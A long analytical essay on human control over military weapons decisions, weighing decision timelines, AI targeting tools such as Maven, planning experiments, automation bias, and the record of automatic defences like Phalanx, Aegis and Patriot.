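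Gliders are harder to deal with than ballistic missiles, partly because they fly lower. Suppose one of each travels 2,000 km at an average of 2 km per second. The flight takes about 17 minutes, which is within the 15 to 30 minutes that the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* gives for hypersonic strikes over thousands of kilometres. The ballistic missile might climb to 300 km, where a powerful enough radar at the target could see it from more than 2,000 km away, so it would be visible for most of its flight. If the glider stays at 40 km, it appears above the horizon only 840 km away, with seven minutes left.

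In practice a radar may detect the glider later. Suppose the interceptor flies at 1.5 km per second, it has to meet the glider at least 50 km away, and the other steps again take ten seconds. The time left for a person to decide would be about six minutes if the radar detected the glider at 840 km, three minutes at 500 km, 90 seconds at 320 km and 20 seconds at 180 km. Emil Michael's 90-second scenario is therefore realistic for a defender with a weak or badly placed radar. But the Mason's captain had at most 15 seconds, so 90 seconds is enough for a prepared crew to approve a shot.

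Golden Dome, the shield Michael had in mind, may have to work faster. An interceptor in orbit might try to hit the missile while its booster was still burning. If the booster burned for 180 seconds, satellites took 45 seconds to detect and track it, and the interceptor needed 100 seconds to reach it, a person would have 35 seconds to decide. A person could still approve the shot, but an interceptor flying at 5 km per second loses 50 km of reach for every ten seconds it waits, so the shield would need more satellites to cover the same area. If the booster burned for only two minutes, this interceptor would arrive too late even if it launched automatically.

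US satellites would probably detect the launch, but nobody could predict the glider's path from it because the glider can turn, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. For the first ten minutes of the 17-minute flight, the defenders might know that a weapon was coming without knowing which ship or base it would hit. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* warns that late detection by ground radar leaves "minimal time" to launch interceptors.

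Satellites that tracked the glider throughout its flight could cover those ten minutes. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building some as part of a planned network of 550 satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The tracking satellites are meant to warn of hypersonic missiles and help weapons aim at them. As the glider flew on, it could reach fewer targets. Commanders could use the time to alert the ships still in danger and authorise them to fire if it turned towards them. The crews would then have little to decide at the end.

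Warning can also come from the enemy's preparations. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told CBS that Houthi reconnaissance drones often appeared five or ten minutes before a missile. A captain who recognised the pattern could use those minutes to clear the deck and prepare the weapons, although some attacks would come without a drone.

Faster approval won't help if the interceptor misses. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (2026), a US Air Force research centre, describes a 2022 Chinese academic paper that proposes using AI to steer gliders around interceptors and radars. An interceptor would have to respond to these turns in flight, but it can steer itself after a person approves the launch. Removing the person would let the ship launch sooner and perhaps try again, but it wouldn't make the interceptor more agile.

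### When there are minutes or hours

Even attackers who use the fastest weapons usually have time for a human decision. White (2026), in *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses*, recounts that Pete Hegseth, before becoming defense secretary, said China could hit US aircraft carriers in the Pacific within 20 minutes. White used to run the Pentagon's hypersonics work and now advises companies that make such weapons, some of which helped fund his report. Taking 15 seconds for a human decision would lengthen a 20-minute strike by about 1 percent.

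Most strikes are slower than that. White writes that the United States has traditionally used subsonic weapons in wars where the relevant time is "measured in hours and days". A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second needs 100 minutes to cover 1,500 km, so an officer who spends a minute checking the target again makes the strike take 1 percent longer. The delay doesn't matter if the target is a building. A warship moving at 30 knots would travel almost a kilometre in that minute, but it would travel more than 90 km during the missile's flight, so the missile needs updates or its own way of finding the ship anyway. White also says that finding targets and directing long-range missiles at them currently takes "considerable time and effort". As in the Army's Project Convergence trials, commanders would often gain more by speeding up that work than by skipping the final approval.

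A mobile missile launcher is one of the harder cases. Suppose it stops for 15 minutes, American forces take five minutes to find it, and their missile takes eight minutes to arrive. An officer then has two minutes to approve the strike. If finding the launcher takes seven minutes, the officer has no time, and only an automatic launch or advance authorisation would work. This is the best example of an attack on land that fits premise 1. But the officer would have two minutes again if the missile were based close enough to arrive in six minutes.

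The decision to start an attack usually takes even longer. The USS Carney faced 19 Houthi threats on 19 October 2023, and its crew had seconds to respond to the fastest kind. Twelve weeks later, on 11 January 2024, American forces began regularly striking the Houthis' launch sites in Yemen.

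## Whether a human check improves fast decisions

Even if a crew has time to approve a shot, it may do better without the approval. A human check is worth having if the person stops enough bad shots to make up for the delay and any good shots the person stops by mistake.

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 shots and 800 of them are right. A person vetoes half of the 200 wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones, so the check prevents 100 mistakes and loses 40 good shots. Now suppose the machine improves until 988 of its 1,000 proposals are right, which is about the score General Murray gave for the Army's experimental algorithms. If the person vetoes at the same rates, the check prevents 6 mistakes and loses 49 good shots.

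Whether to keep the check then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A commander should keep it if the wrong shots it prevents would hit airliners and the correct shots it prevents would only have destroyed cheap scout drones. If those correct shots would have stopped missiles heading for a crowded ship, the commander should probably drop it.

### Dogfights

Machines have done best against people in close air combat. Eight teams built AI pilots for a simulated F-16 for DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which held their final in August 2020. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset 5–0. The AI often flew straight at the pilot and fired just before the two aircraft passed each other, an attack that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

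The simulator gave the AI the exact position and speed of the other aircraft at every moment, information no real pilot has. Each fight had only one other aircraft, and it was always the enemy. The contest therefore tested flying and aiming, but not finding a target, identifying it or deciding whether to shoot.

DARPA and the Air Force then put AI into a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, the same one Kendall flew in. In September 2023 it fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within about 600 metres of each other. The X-62A carried safety pilots, who did not have to take over during the fights. DARPA did not reveal who won. Like Kendall's flight, these dogfights tested manoeuvring but not the choice of target, and nobody fired a real weapon.

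Two tests in 2025 took place at longer ranges. In May and June, the Swedish company Saab let an AI called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range, including against another real Gripen. Centaur also signalled when to fire, but the pilot controlled the weapons. In December, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with a missile over Australia. A crewed fighter had found and tracked the target, and an operator on a radar aircraft authorised the shot.

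Whether there is time to ask a person depends on the range. When the enemy is 40 km away, a pilot can usually take two seconds to approve a shot, even though an incoming missile gets closer in the meantime. In a gunfight, the enemy may cross the line of fire for less than a second, so stopping for approval would lose the shot. But the pilot could identify the enemy aircraft beforehand and authorise the AI to attack it, leaving the AI to pick the moment. A person would then make the decision that the dogfight trials left out, without delaying the AI during the gunfight.

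There is less reason to trust machines with that decision. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven, the military's main AI targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's score fell below 30 percent. Bloomberg published these figures in 2024, so the current version may be much better. But they differ greatly from Murray's 98.8 percent, which suggests that results depend heavily on the test.

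### Battle plans in eight seconds

Planning an attack is a slower task than a dogfight, and machines have a bigger lead in speed. The US Air Force compared people with AI tools in three experiments in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, according to the Air Force, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. The other two gave these results:

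| | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2: speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-2: accuracy | No figure given | "On par" with people by one account; some plans unworkable by another |
| DASH-3: speed | About 19 minutes | Up to 90 percent faster |
| DASH-3: workable plans | 48 percent | 97 percent for the best tool |

In DASH-2, the planners had to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said some of the AI's plans would have failed. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so he wanted a human in the loop for the foreseeable future. The Air Force's own article, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was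 more positive. It reported that the software was as accurate as people, and that in one case a small change would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Both accounts could be right, since the human staff may have made as many errors as the software.

As a rough calculation, suppose 70 percent of the AI's plans work and an officer spends a minute checking each of three. The officer finishes in just over three minutes, whereas a human staff would need sixteen to write three plans. An enemy who used its AI's first plan unchecked would start three minutes sooner, with a 30 percent chance that the plan was flawed. If the aircraft need an hour to reach their targets, the check is worth the delay. Subtle errors might take longer than a minute to find, but the officer could spend four minutes on each plan and still finish before the human staff.

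DASH-3 is more favourable to removing the person, because the best tool made far fewer errors than the people did. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot parts of them under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could use them.

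The comparison is reasonably realistic for the humans, because a surprise attack would also confront tired people with unfamiliar problems. It is less realistic for the machine, because in an attack there may be no time to tidy the data. The six tools also performed only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in making an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of them was ready for operational use.

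### People and machines together

The DASH figures above compare people with machines. Robert Work claimed that the two together would beat either alone, and testing that also requires a score for people and machines working together.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than people alone, so AI usually helped the person even though the person usually worsened the AI's performance.

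Across the experiments, combining people with an AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters for Work's claim. In one experiment on recognising birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. People who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the AI, but people who are worse at the task than the AI often overrule it when it is right.

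These experiments predate the current models, and most participants risked nothing by being wrong. But two later medical trials by Goh and colleagues, which used the language model GPT-4, support the result. In the first, published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. They scored about 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored about 92 percent. In the second, published in 2025, 92 doctors made treatment decisions. Those with GPT-4 did better than those without it but took roughly two minutes longer per case, and they did about as well as the model alone.

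The doctors in these trials had only the written case, which the model also had. A doctor at a bedside might notice that a patient looks much sicker than one would expect from the notes. Work's claim is most plausible where the person has information the machine lacks, for example that a friendly helicopter has lost its identification signal and is on its way home.

### What happened in chess

In a 2015 speech, Robert Work offered as evidence a 2005 online chess tournament in which players could use any computers they liked. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, beating grandmasters who also had computer help. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. People were therefore still improving computer play eight years after a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

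That advantage has since almost disappeared. In correspondence chess, players may use computers, and nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have been draws. If players could still find many winning moves that their computers missed, there should be more wins. Players can take days over a move, so shortage of time can't explain the change. Programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one will usually make the move worse.

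The same could happen with tasks such as steering a missile or assigning interceptors to drones, where engineers can define success and test a machine millions of times. In the example of 1,000 shots, the person performed as well as before but became less useful because the machine improved.

Chess is a poor guide to identifying a target, though. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and neither player can disguise a piece as the opponent's. Each game also ends with a known result. A military may never learn whether the people it killed in a building were soldiers, so it can't easily correct the machine or even measure how often it is wrong.

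### When people accept whatever the machine suggests

The 1,000-shot example assumed that the person looks properly at each proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook contrary evidence, can make the check a formality. US reviews of the 2003 Patriot accidents raised the problem of crews trusting an automatic system too much.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants said whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested, and compared the answers with how much each participant knew about AI.

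People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore lead wary military operators to trust AI too much. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures in safety, and a trained crew might behave differently, especially after seeing the machine fail.

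An example from war suggests that a check can also fail because the person checks the wrong thing. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts how the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members and made errors up to 10 percent of the time. The outlet's sources said they might spend 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check would catch a woman selected by mistake, but not a male civilian. The Israeli military disputes this account and says analysts have to verify each target independently.

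### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, US forces almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that it carried nuclear parts. The report had passed through several people. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format made the conclusion look like ordinary intelligence work.

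Commanders believed it, and aircraft were already in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. One of the four people who spoke to Lillis and Cohen said the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, and China might have responded to a boarding only with a protest.

Human review failed when the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer and when commanders acted on the report. It worked when somebody rechecked the evidence. Keating notes that nobody has publicly explained how officials discovered the error, so it may have been luck. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no joint guidelines for catching them.

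AI may have made an old problem worse. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the sources. Extra time to reread reports written with AI doesn't help a commander who can't tell which claims came from a document and which came from a chatbot.

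### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that a US airstrike had killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

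The error began in US records, which still listed the Minab school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite pictures taken years before the strike showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. At least some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database, according to officials cited in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

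Accounts of the AI's role in the strike have changed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers and others familiar with the campaign blamed people alone. They said the base was a fixed target, probably from a list the military had built over decades. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. These accounts are consistent if people created the false record and Maven passed it on. No published account claims that Maven ordered the attack or launched the missiles.

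People had several chances to stop the strike on the Minab school. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) describes alerts that the targeting software displayed when intelligence needed checking again. Sources told Cohen that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Bloomberg also reported that the military's specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. It isn't publicly known what any such person saw or how long they had.

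US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken about 167 hours, which 21 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Ten minutes might have been enough to compare an old satellite picture with a new one or to search for the site online, where, according to Albergotti, the school appeared in Iranian business listings. The military may have wanted to hit everything at once, before Iranian forces could scatter, but this building could not move, so nothing about the target itself made a slow check dangerous.

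### Remove the person or improve the check

Someone who agrees with Kendall can argue that the person on the ship report and the people at Minab added delay and a false sense of safety, so a military might as well remove them and spend the effort on better machines. A critic can argue that people failed because they had poor information or chose to hurry, and that a military should give them the sources, time and authority to say no.

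The cases support the critic. If Maven had launched the missiles at Minab automatically, it would have used the same false record and hit the same school. The boarding of the Chinese ship would probably have gone ahead if nobody had rechecked the intelligence. Both decisions allowed hours for a check, whereas Kendall's argument is about decisions that take seconds.

Better AI might have helped at Minab, though. Albergotti thinks it would have been less likely than people to miss the changes in the satellite pictures. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal for software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Keating says Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. Both measures use AI to slow down doubtful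 strikes, whereas removing the person is meant to speed up every strike. They may not be enough by themselves. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians.

The argument for removing the person is stronger on a ship under attack. A sailor with eight seconds to approve a shot sees the same radar track the computer is using and has no time to look for anything else. The sailor might still know that a friendly aircraft is nearby, but could allow for that in an advance authorisation, so approving each shot would add little.

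Kendall has suggested finding out which weapons belong in which group by putting operators through intensive simulations and recording whether each of their interventions was necessary, according to Air Force Times. The results would show how often people stop a wrong shot and how often they stop a right one, which the 1,000-shot example had to assume. The simulations would need to hide a few mistakes among hundreds of correct proposals, because an operator who expects a mistake will look harder than one who has seen the machine be right for hours.

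## What automatic air and missile defences show

The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, like the Phalanx gun, have long had fully automated modes for threats too fast or numerous for people to handle, according to Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024). A sailor who has eight seconds to approve a shot can already leave the decision to a machine, and US rules allow this. People who think the degree of human control should depend on the task can therefore answer Kendall that defending against the attacks that best fit premise 1 requires no change in the rules.

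Kendall could cite the same weapons. Navies built automatic modes because they doubted that crews would always react quickly enough, which supports his point about the last seconds of a missile's flight. The disagreement is about how much else the example supports.

### How the automatic modes work

The Phalanx puts a radar, a computer and a six-barrelled gun on one mount. The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second and reaches about 1.5 km, a distance that a missile just under the speed of sound covers in five seconds. A sailor at a console selects the mode, under the captain's orders. In automatic mode the computer applies a few tests to each object on the radar:

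- Is the object getting closer?
- Is its speed within the limits set beforehand?
- Is it heading for the ship, or could it still turn and hit it?

If the object passes all three, the gun fires. The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim. The sailor can order the gun to hold fire, though five seconds leaves little time to notice a mistake.

The Phalanx doesn't check for the identification signals that friendly aircraft transmit. During an exercise in 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's reach.

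Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radar to its missiles and engages targets at much longer range. The crew writes if-then rules for it, which the Navy calls doctrine. A rule might cover anything flying low and fast towards the ship from one direction without a friendly signal. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings. In three, a person must approve the launch, and the settings differ in how much of the preparation the computer does. In the fourth, Auto-Special, Aegis launches at whatever fits the active rules unless somebody stops it. The captain approves the rules and decides when to activate them. The crew can cancel one engagement, switch off a rule, or turn a key that blocks every launch.

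The US Army's Patriot system protects bases and cities against aircraft and ballistic missiles. A few soldiers run each battery from a control van. The computer classifies each object it tracks by speed, height and path, and ranks the threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot launches at threats that meet its firing criteria unless the operator intervenes. Crews can use automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft, but this depends on the computer distinguishing missiles from aircraft, which it failed to do in 2003.

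### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense exempts some automatic defences from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. To qualify, a weapon must meet these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- It selects and engages equipment, which the directive calls "materiel targets".
- It provides local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks.
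- It protects a base with people on it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.

A separate clause exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. It doesn't mention local defence or time-critical attacks, so a gun defending an uncrewed vessel seems to face fewer conditions than one defending a crewed ship. The 2012 directive covered only crewed platforms and bases. The 2023 version added uncrewed ones and allowed the weapon to be located away from the base or ship it protects.

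The directive does not define "local" or "time-critical". "Materiel" is also less restrictive than it sounds, because a fighter aircraft is equipment even with a pilot inside. The exemption therefore appears to cover automatic fire at crewed aircraft, where a mistake could kill the crew.

Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment. Officials must record why a weapon qualifies before formal development and again before fielding. A commander needs the senior approvals before using an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover, so the Navy could not turn an exempt defensive gun into an autonomous attack weapon just by issuing new orders.

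No revised directive appears to be public yet, so it isn't clear whether the 2026 rewrite keeps the exemption, which the White House memorandum doesn't mention. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate committee's draft would write the directive's existing review process into law. That would make it harder for a later defense secretary to loosen the process alone.

### How campaigners and governments treat these defences

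Most proposals for limits on autonomous weapons would allow a ship's automatic gun. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the situation. A Phalanx gun firing at missiles on the open sea could meet all of these conditions.

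In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch classed the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as automatic rather than fully autonomous. But it called such defences a step towards autonomy and questioned how much supervision a person can provide in a few seconds. In 2016, France told other governments that existing automatic systems were not lethal autonomous weapons.

The French and Red Cross approaches would both let a navy keep its guns. But if a ship left an automatic gun on in a crowded harbour, a treaty using the French definition wouldn't restrict it, while one using the Red Cross approach might, because the situation has changed. States were due to decide at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026 whether to negotiate a treaty (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). A government that fears losing its missile defences has a reason to bargain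 over the wording, but little reason to refuse to negotiate.

### Why an incoming missile is an easier case

A missile flying at a ship on the open sea has nobody aboard and usually few civilians near it, and its course is largely enough to identify it. The engagement lasts seconds, and the crew can switch off the automatic mode when the attack is over.

The area is small too. A gun that reaches 1.5 km covers a circle of about 7 square kilometres around the ship. An attack drone that searches a square 50 km on each side covers 2,500 square kilometres, roughly 350 times as much, and its commander can't know everyone in that area.

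These conditions are worse on land. Defense One notes that a mistaken shot from a ship in open water is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that automatic defence is now spreading to land-based anti-drone weapons. When the Army took a version of the Phalanx to Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, it used ammunition that destroys itself in the air, because ordinary rounds would have fallen on the people below.

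ARI points out that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why they fired, whereas a machine-learning program derives its rules from examples and can fail without warning in conditions unlike them. Decades of experience with the older weapons are therefore little help in predicting how a drone that recognises tanks by their appearance will perform, and less help than one might expect with new air defences that use machine learning.

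The Phalanx is evidence for letting a machine defend a ship under limits that people have set, but on its own it doesn't justify sending a machine to find and attack targets, because the behaviour of a lorry parked beside a road doesn't show whether it is a missile carrier.

One old attack weapon, the Israeli Harpy drone, comes closer. It has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. A radar's signal makes it much easier for a machine to recognise than a lorry, but doesn't show whether the radar is next to a hospital. A case for the Harpy would have to rest on what its operators know about the search area, and the record of ships' guns can't provide evidence of that.

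### Kendall's airliner

Kendall rejects using the distinction between defensive and offensive weapons to decide which are acceptable. He writes that the distinction "doesn't work when an autonomous air defense system can engage a civilian airliner", and that most weapons can both attack and defend. He also thinks a ban on arming uncrewed vehicles would not address the problem, since a weapon with a human operator can still run in an autonomous mode. The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot all have human operators and can run autonomously.

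Air defences have shot down airliners. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft didn't answer the ship's radio warnings, and about seven minutes after take-off Captain Will Rogers authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard.

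The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It concluded that stress and a fixation on the expected attack had probably led crew members to distort what their screens showed. Rogers, the human in the loop, approved the shot based on their false reports.

Someone who agrees with Kendall about speed could argue that a machine would have done better because it had the right data, but that depends on its rules. If they had excluded climbing aircraft with civilian codes, Aegis would not have fired on the airliner, though an enemy could imitate such an aircraft. Aegis would have fired sooner if the rules had covered anything that approached from Iran and ignored warnings.

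Iran made a similar mistake in January 2020, when one of its air-defence crews shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed 176 people. Iran's investigators blamed the crew for failing to realign its radar after moving it, and the operator for firing without his superiors' approval. Waiting for that approval would have saved the aircraft.

Kendall is therefore right that calling a weapon defensive doesn't make it safe. But a rule can depend on where and how a weapon is used. A Phalanx guarding a ship far out at sea and a long-range missile battery under an air corridor are both defensive, but only the battery has passenger planes flying over it. The officer commanding the battery could require human approval before firing at anything that might be an aircraft, and allow automatic fire only at objects falling at the speed of a ballistic missile.

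Kendall's other point, that the same weapons can be used for defence and attack, matters less for a military's own rules than for a treaty. The Navy's SM-6 missile can hit aircraft, missiles and ships, but an admiral can order crews to use automatic fire only against incoming missiles, then check the ships' records. In the 2024 interview with Breaking Defense, Kendall attributed much of the difficulty to how certain an operator must be that something is a threat before firing. A commander can set that level of certainty separately for each kind of target, even when the same missile can hit all of them.

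### Launchers and drone carriers

The test becomes harder when a defender wants to shoot first. One interceptor fired at an aircraft carrying a hundred drones might do the work of a hundred fired later. This table applies the same conditions to five illustrative cases:

| Target | Already attacking? | Who a mistake might kill | Time to decide | Covered by the exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile 1.5 km from a ship at sea | Yes | Few people | Seconds | Yes |
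| Drones near an air base beside a city | Yes | Airline passengers, residents | Minutes or less | Yes, if supervised |
| Fast boat approaching a ship near a port | Perhaps | Fishermen | A minute or so | Unclear |
| Aircraft about to release drones | Not yet | Crew or passengers | Usually minutes | Unclear |
| Truck preparing to launch drones | Not yet | Other road users | Minutes to hours | Probably not |

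Suppose a ship detects the carrier aircraft 250 km away, flying at 200 metres per second, and expects it to release its drones at 50 km. The captain has 1,000 seconds before the release. Waiting 15 seconds for approval would let the aircraft come 3 km closer, which seems acceptable if the captain can use that time to make sure it isn't a cargo flight. Firing automatically would therefore add almost nothing to the benefit of shooting early.

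If the ship detected the aircraft only 52 km away, the captain would have ten seconds to decide, and the case for automatic fire would be much stronger. The aircraft's course would still be weak evidence of an attack, because airliners often fly towards ships. Authorising automatic fire in advance would be reasonable if the area was closed to civilian flights and the captain knew where every friendly aircraft was. Without that knowledge, it would be safer to wait and use the automatic guns on the drones, even if some got through.

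A boat's approach is weak evidence that it intends to attack. In July 2012 the crew of an American supply ship near Dubai fired on a small boat that had come close despite warnings, and killed an Indian fisherman. People made that decision, but an automatic gun that treated every fast, approaching boat as an attacker would make the same one.

The truck is the clearest case of attack. The exemption covers weapons that "intercept" attempted attacks, and there is nothing to intercept if the truck hasn't launched anything. There may still be no time to approve a strike on a launcher that will drive away within minutes, but the case for striking it automatically has to rest on the ability to find and identify launchers. Admiral Paparo's rule of keeping people in charge of offensive operations would also leave this decision to a person, even though the strike is meant to protect a base.

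### The Patriot deaths of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries did well against missiles but also killed three allied airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes:

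1. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working.
2. Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad.
3. The battery was without its full communications equipment, so the crew had a poorer picture of the traffic around it.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide, and believed that the missile was coming for them. They approved the launch.

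The inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The crew's speed contributed to the deaths. But if the object had been a missile, waiting might have killed the crew.

On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, possibly because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. According to Scharre, the crew received an order to bring the launchers to "ready", and doing so started the launch because the battery was in automatic mode. The interceptors flew towards the false target and hit White's aircraft. The crew could in principle have stopped the launch, but they hadn't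 realised they were starting one.

The Defense Science Board blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between Patriot and other air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that taught crews to trust the software. That way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced only nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft about, even a very small chance of mistaking one for a missile was dangerous. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

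A person was in the loop for the Tornado shootdown and on the loop for the F/A-18 shootdown, but in both cases the computer's false classification decided the outcome. The soldiers would have needed independent information, such as another unit's radar track, to have a good reason to overrule it.

### The Red Sea and after

The longest recent test for American warships began in October 2023, against the Houthis. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said in January 2025 that the ships had fired about 220 defensive missiles and 160 rounds from their main guns over 15 months. The Navy had reported no hits on its warships in that period. Captains had only seconds to approve shots at the fastest missiles, so this record is good evidence that crews can often keep up. It is weaker evidence about saturation attacks.

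American officials told CNN that on 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx, the ship's last line of defence, to shoot down a cruise missile that had come within about a mile. The automatic mode is meant for missiles that get this close.

The worst American mistake came from an Aegis ship with people making the decisions. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting, the Harry S. Truman. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped. The cruiser's crew had dealt with Houthi drones and missiles earlier and mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles. The Navy's investigation blamed problems with identification equipment, a poor understanding of the situation among those in the ship's combat centre, and too little training with the rest of the carrier group.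 It found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available.

In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an unidentified drone after checking with allied forces, none of which recognised it. The drone was an American Reaper, which escaped because both missiles failed. Because the crew had already checked with allies, more time to decide would have helped only if somebody had used it to find the Reaper's operators.

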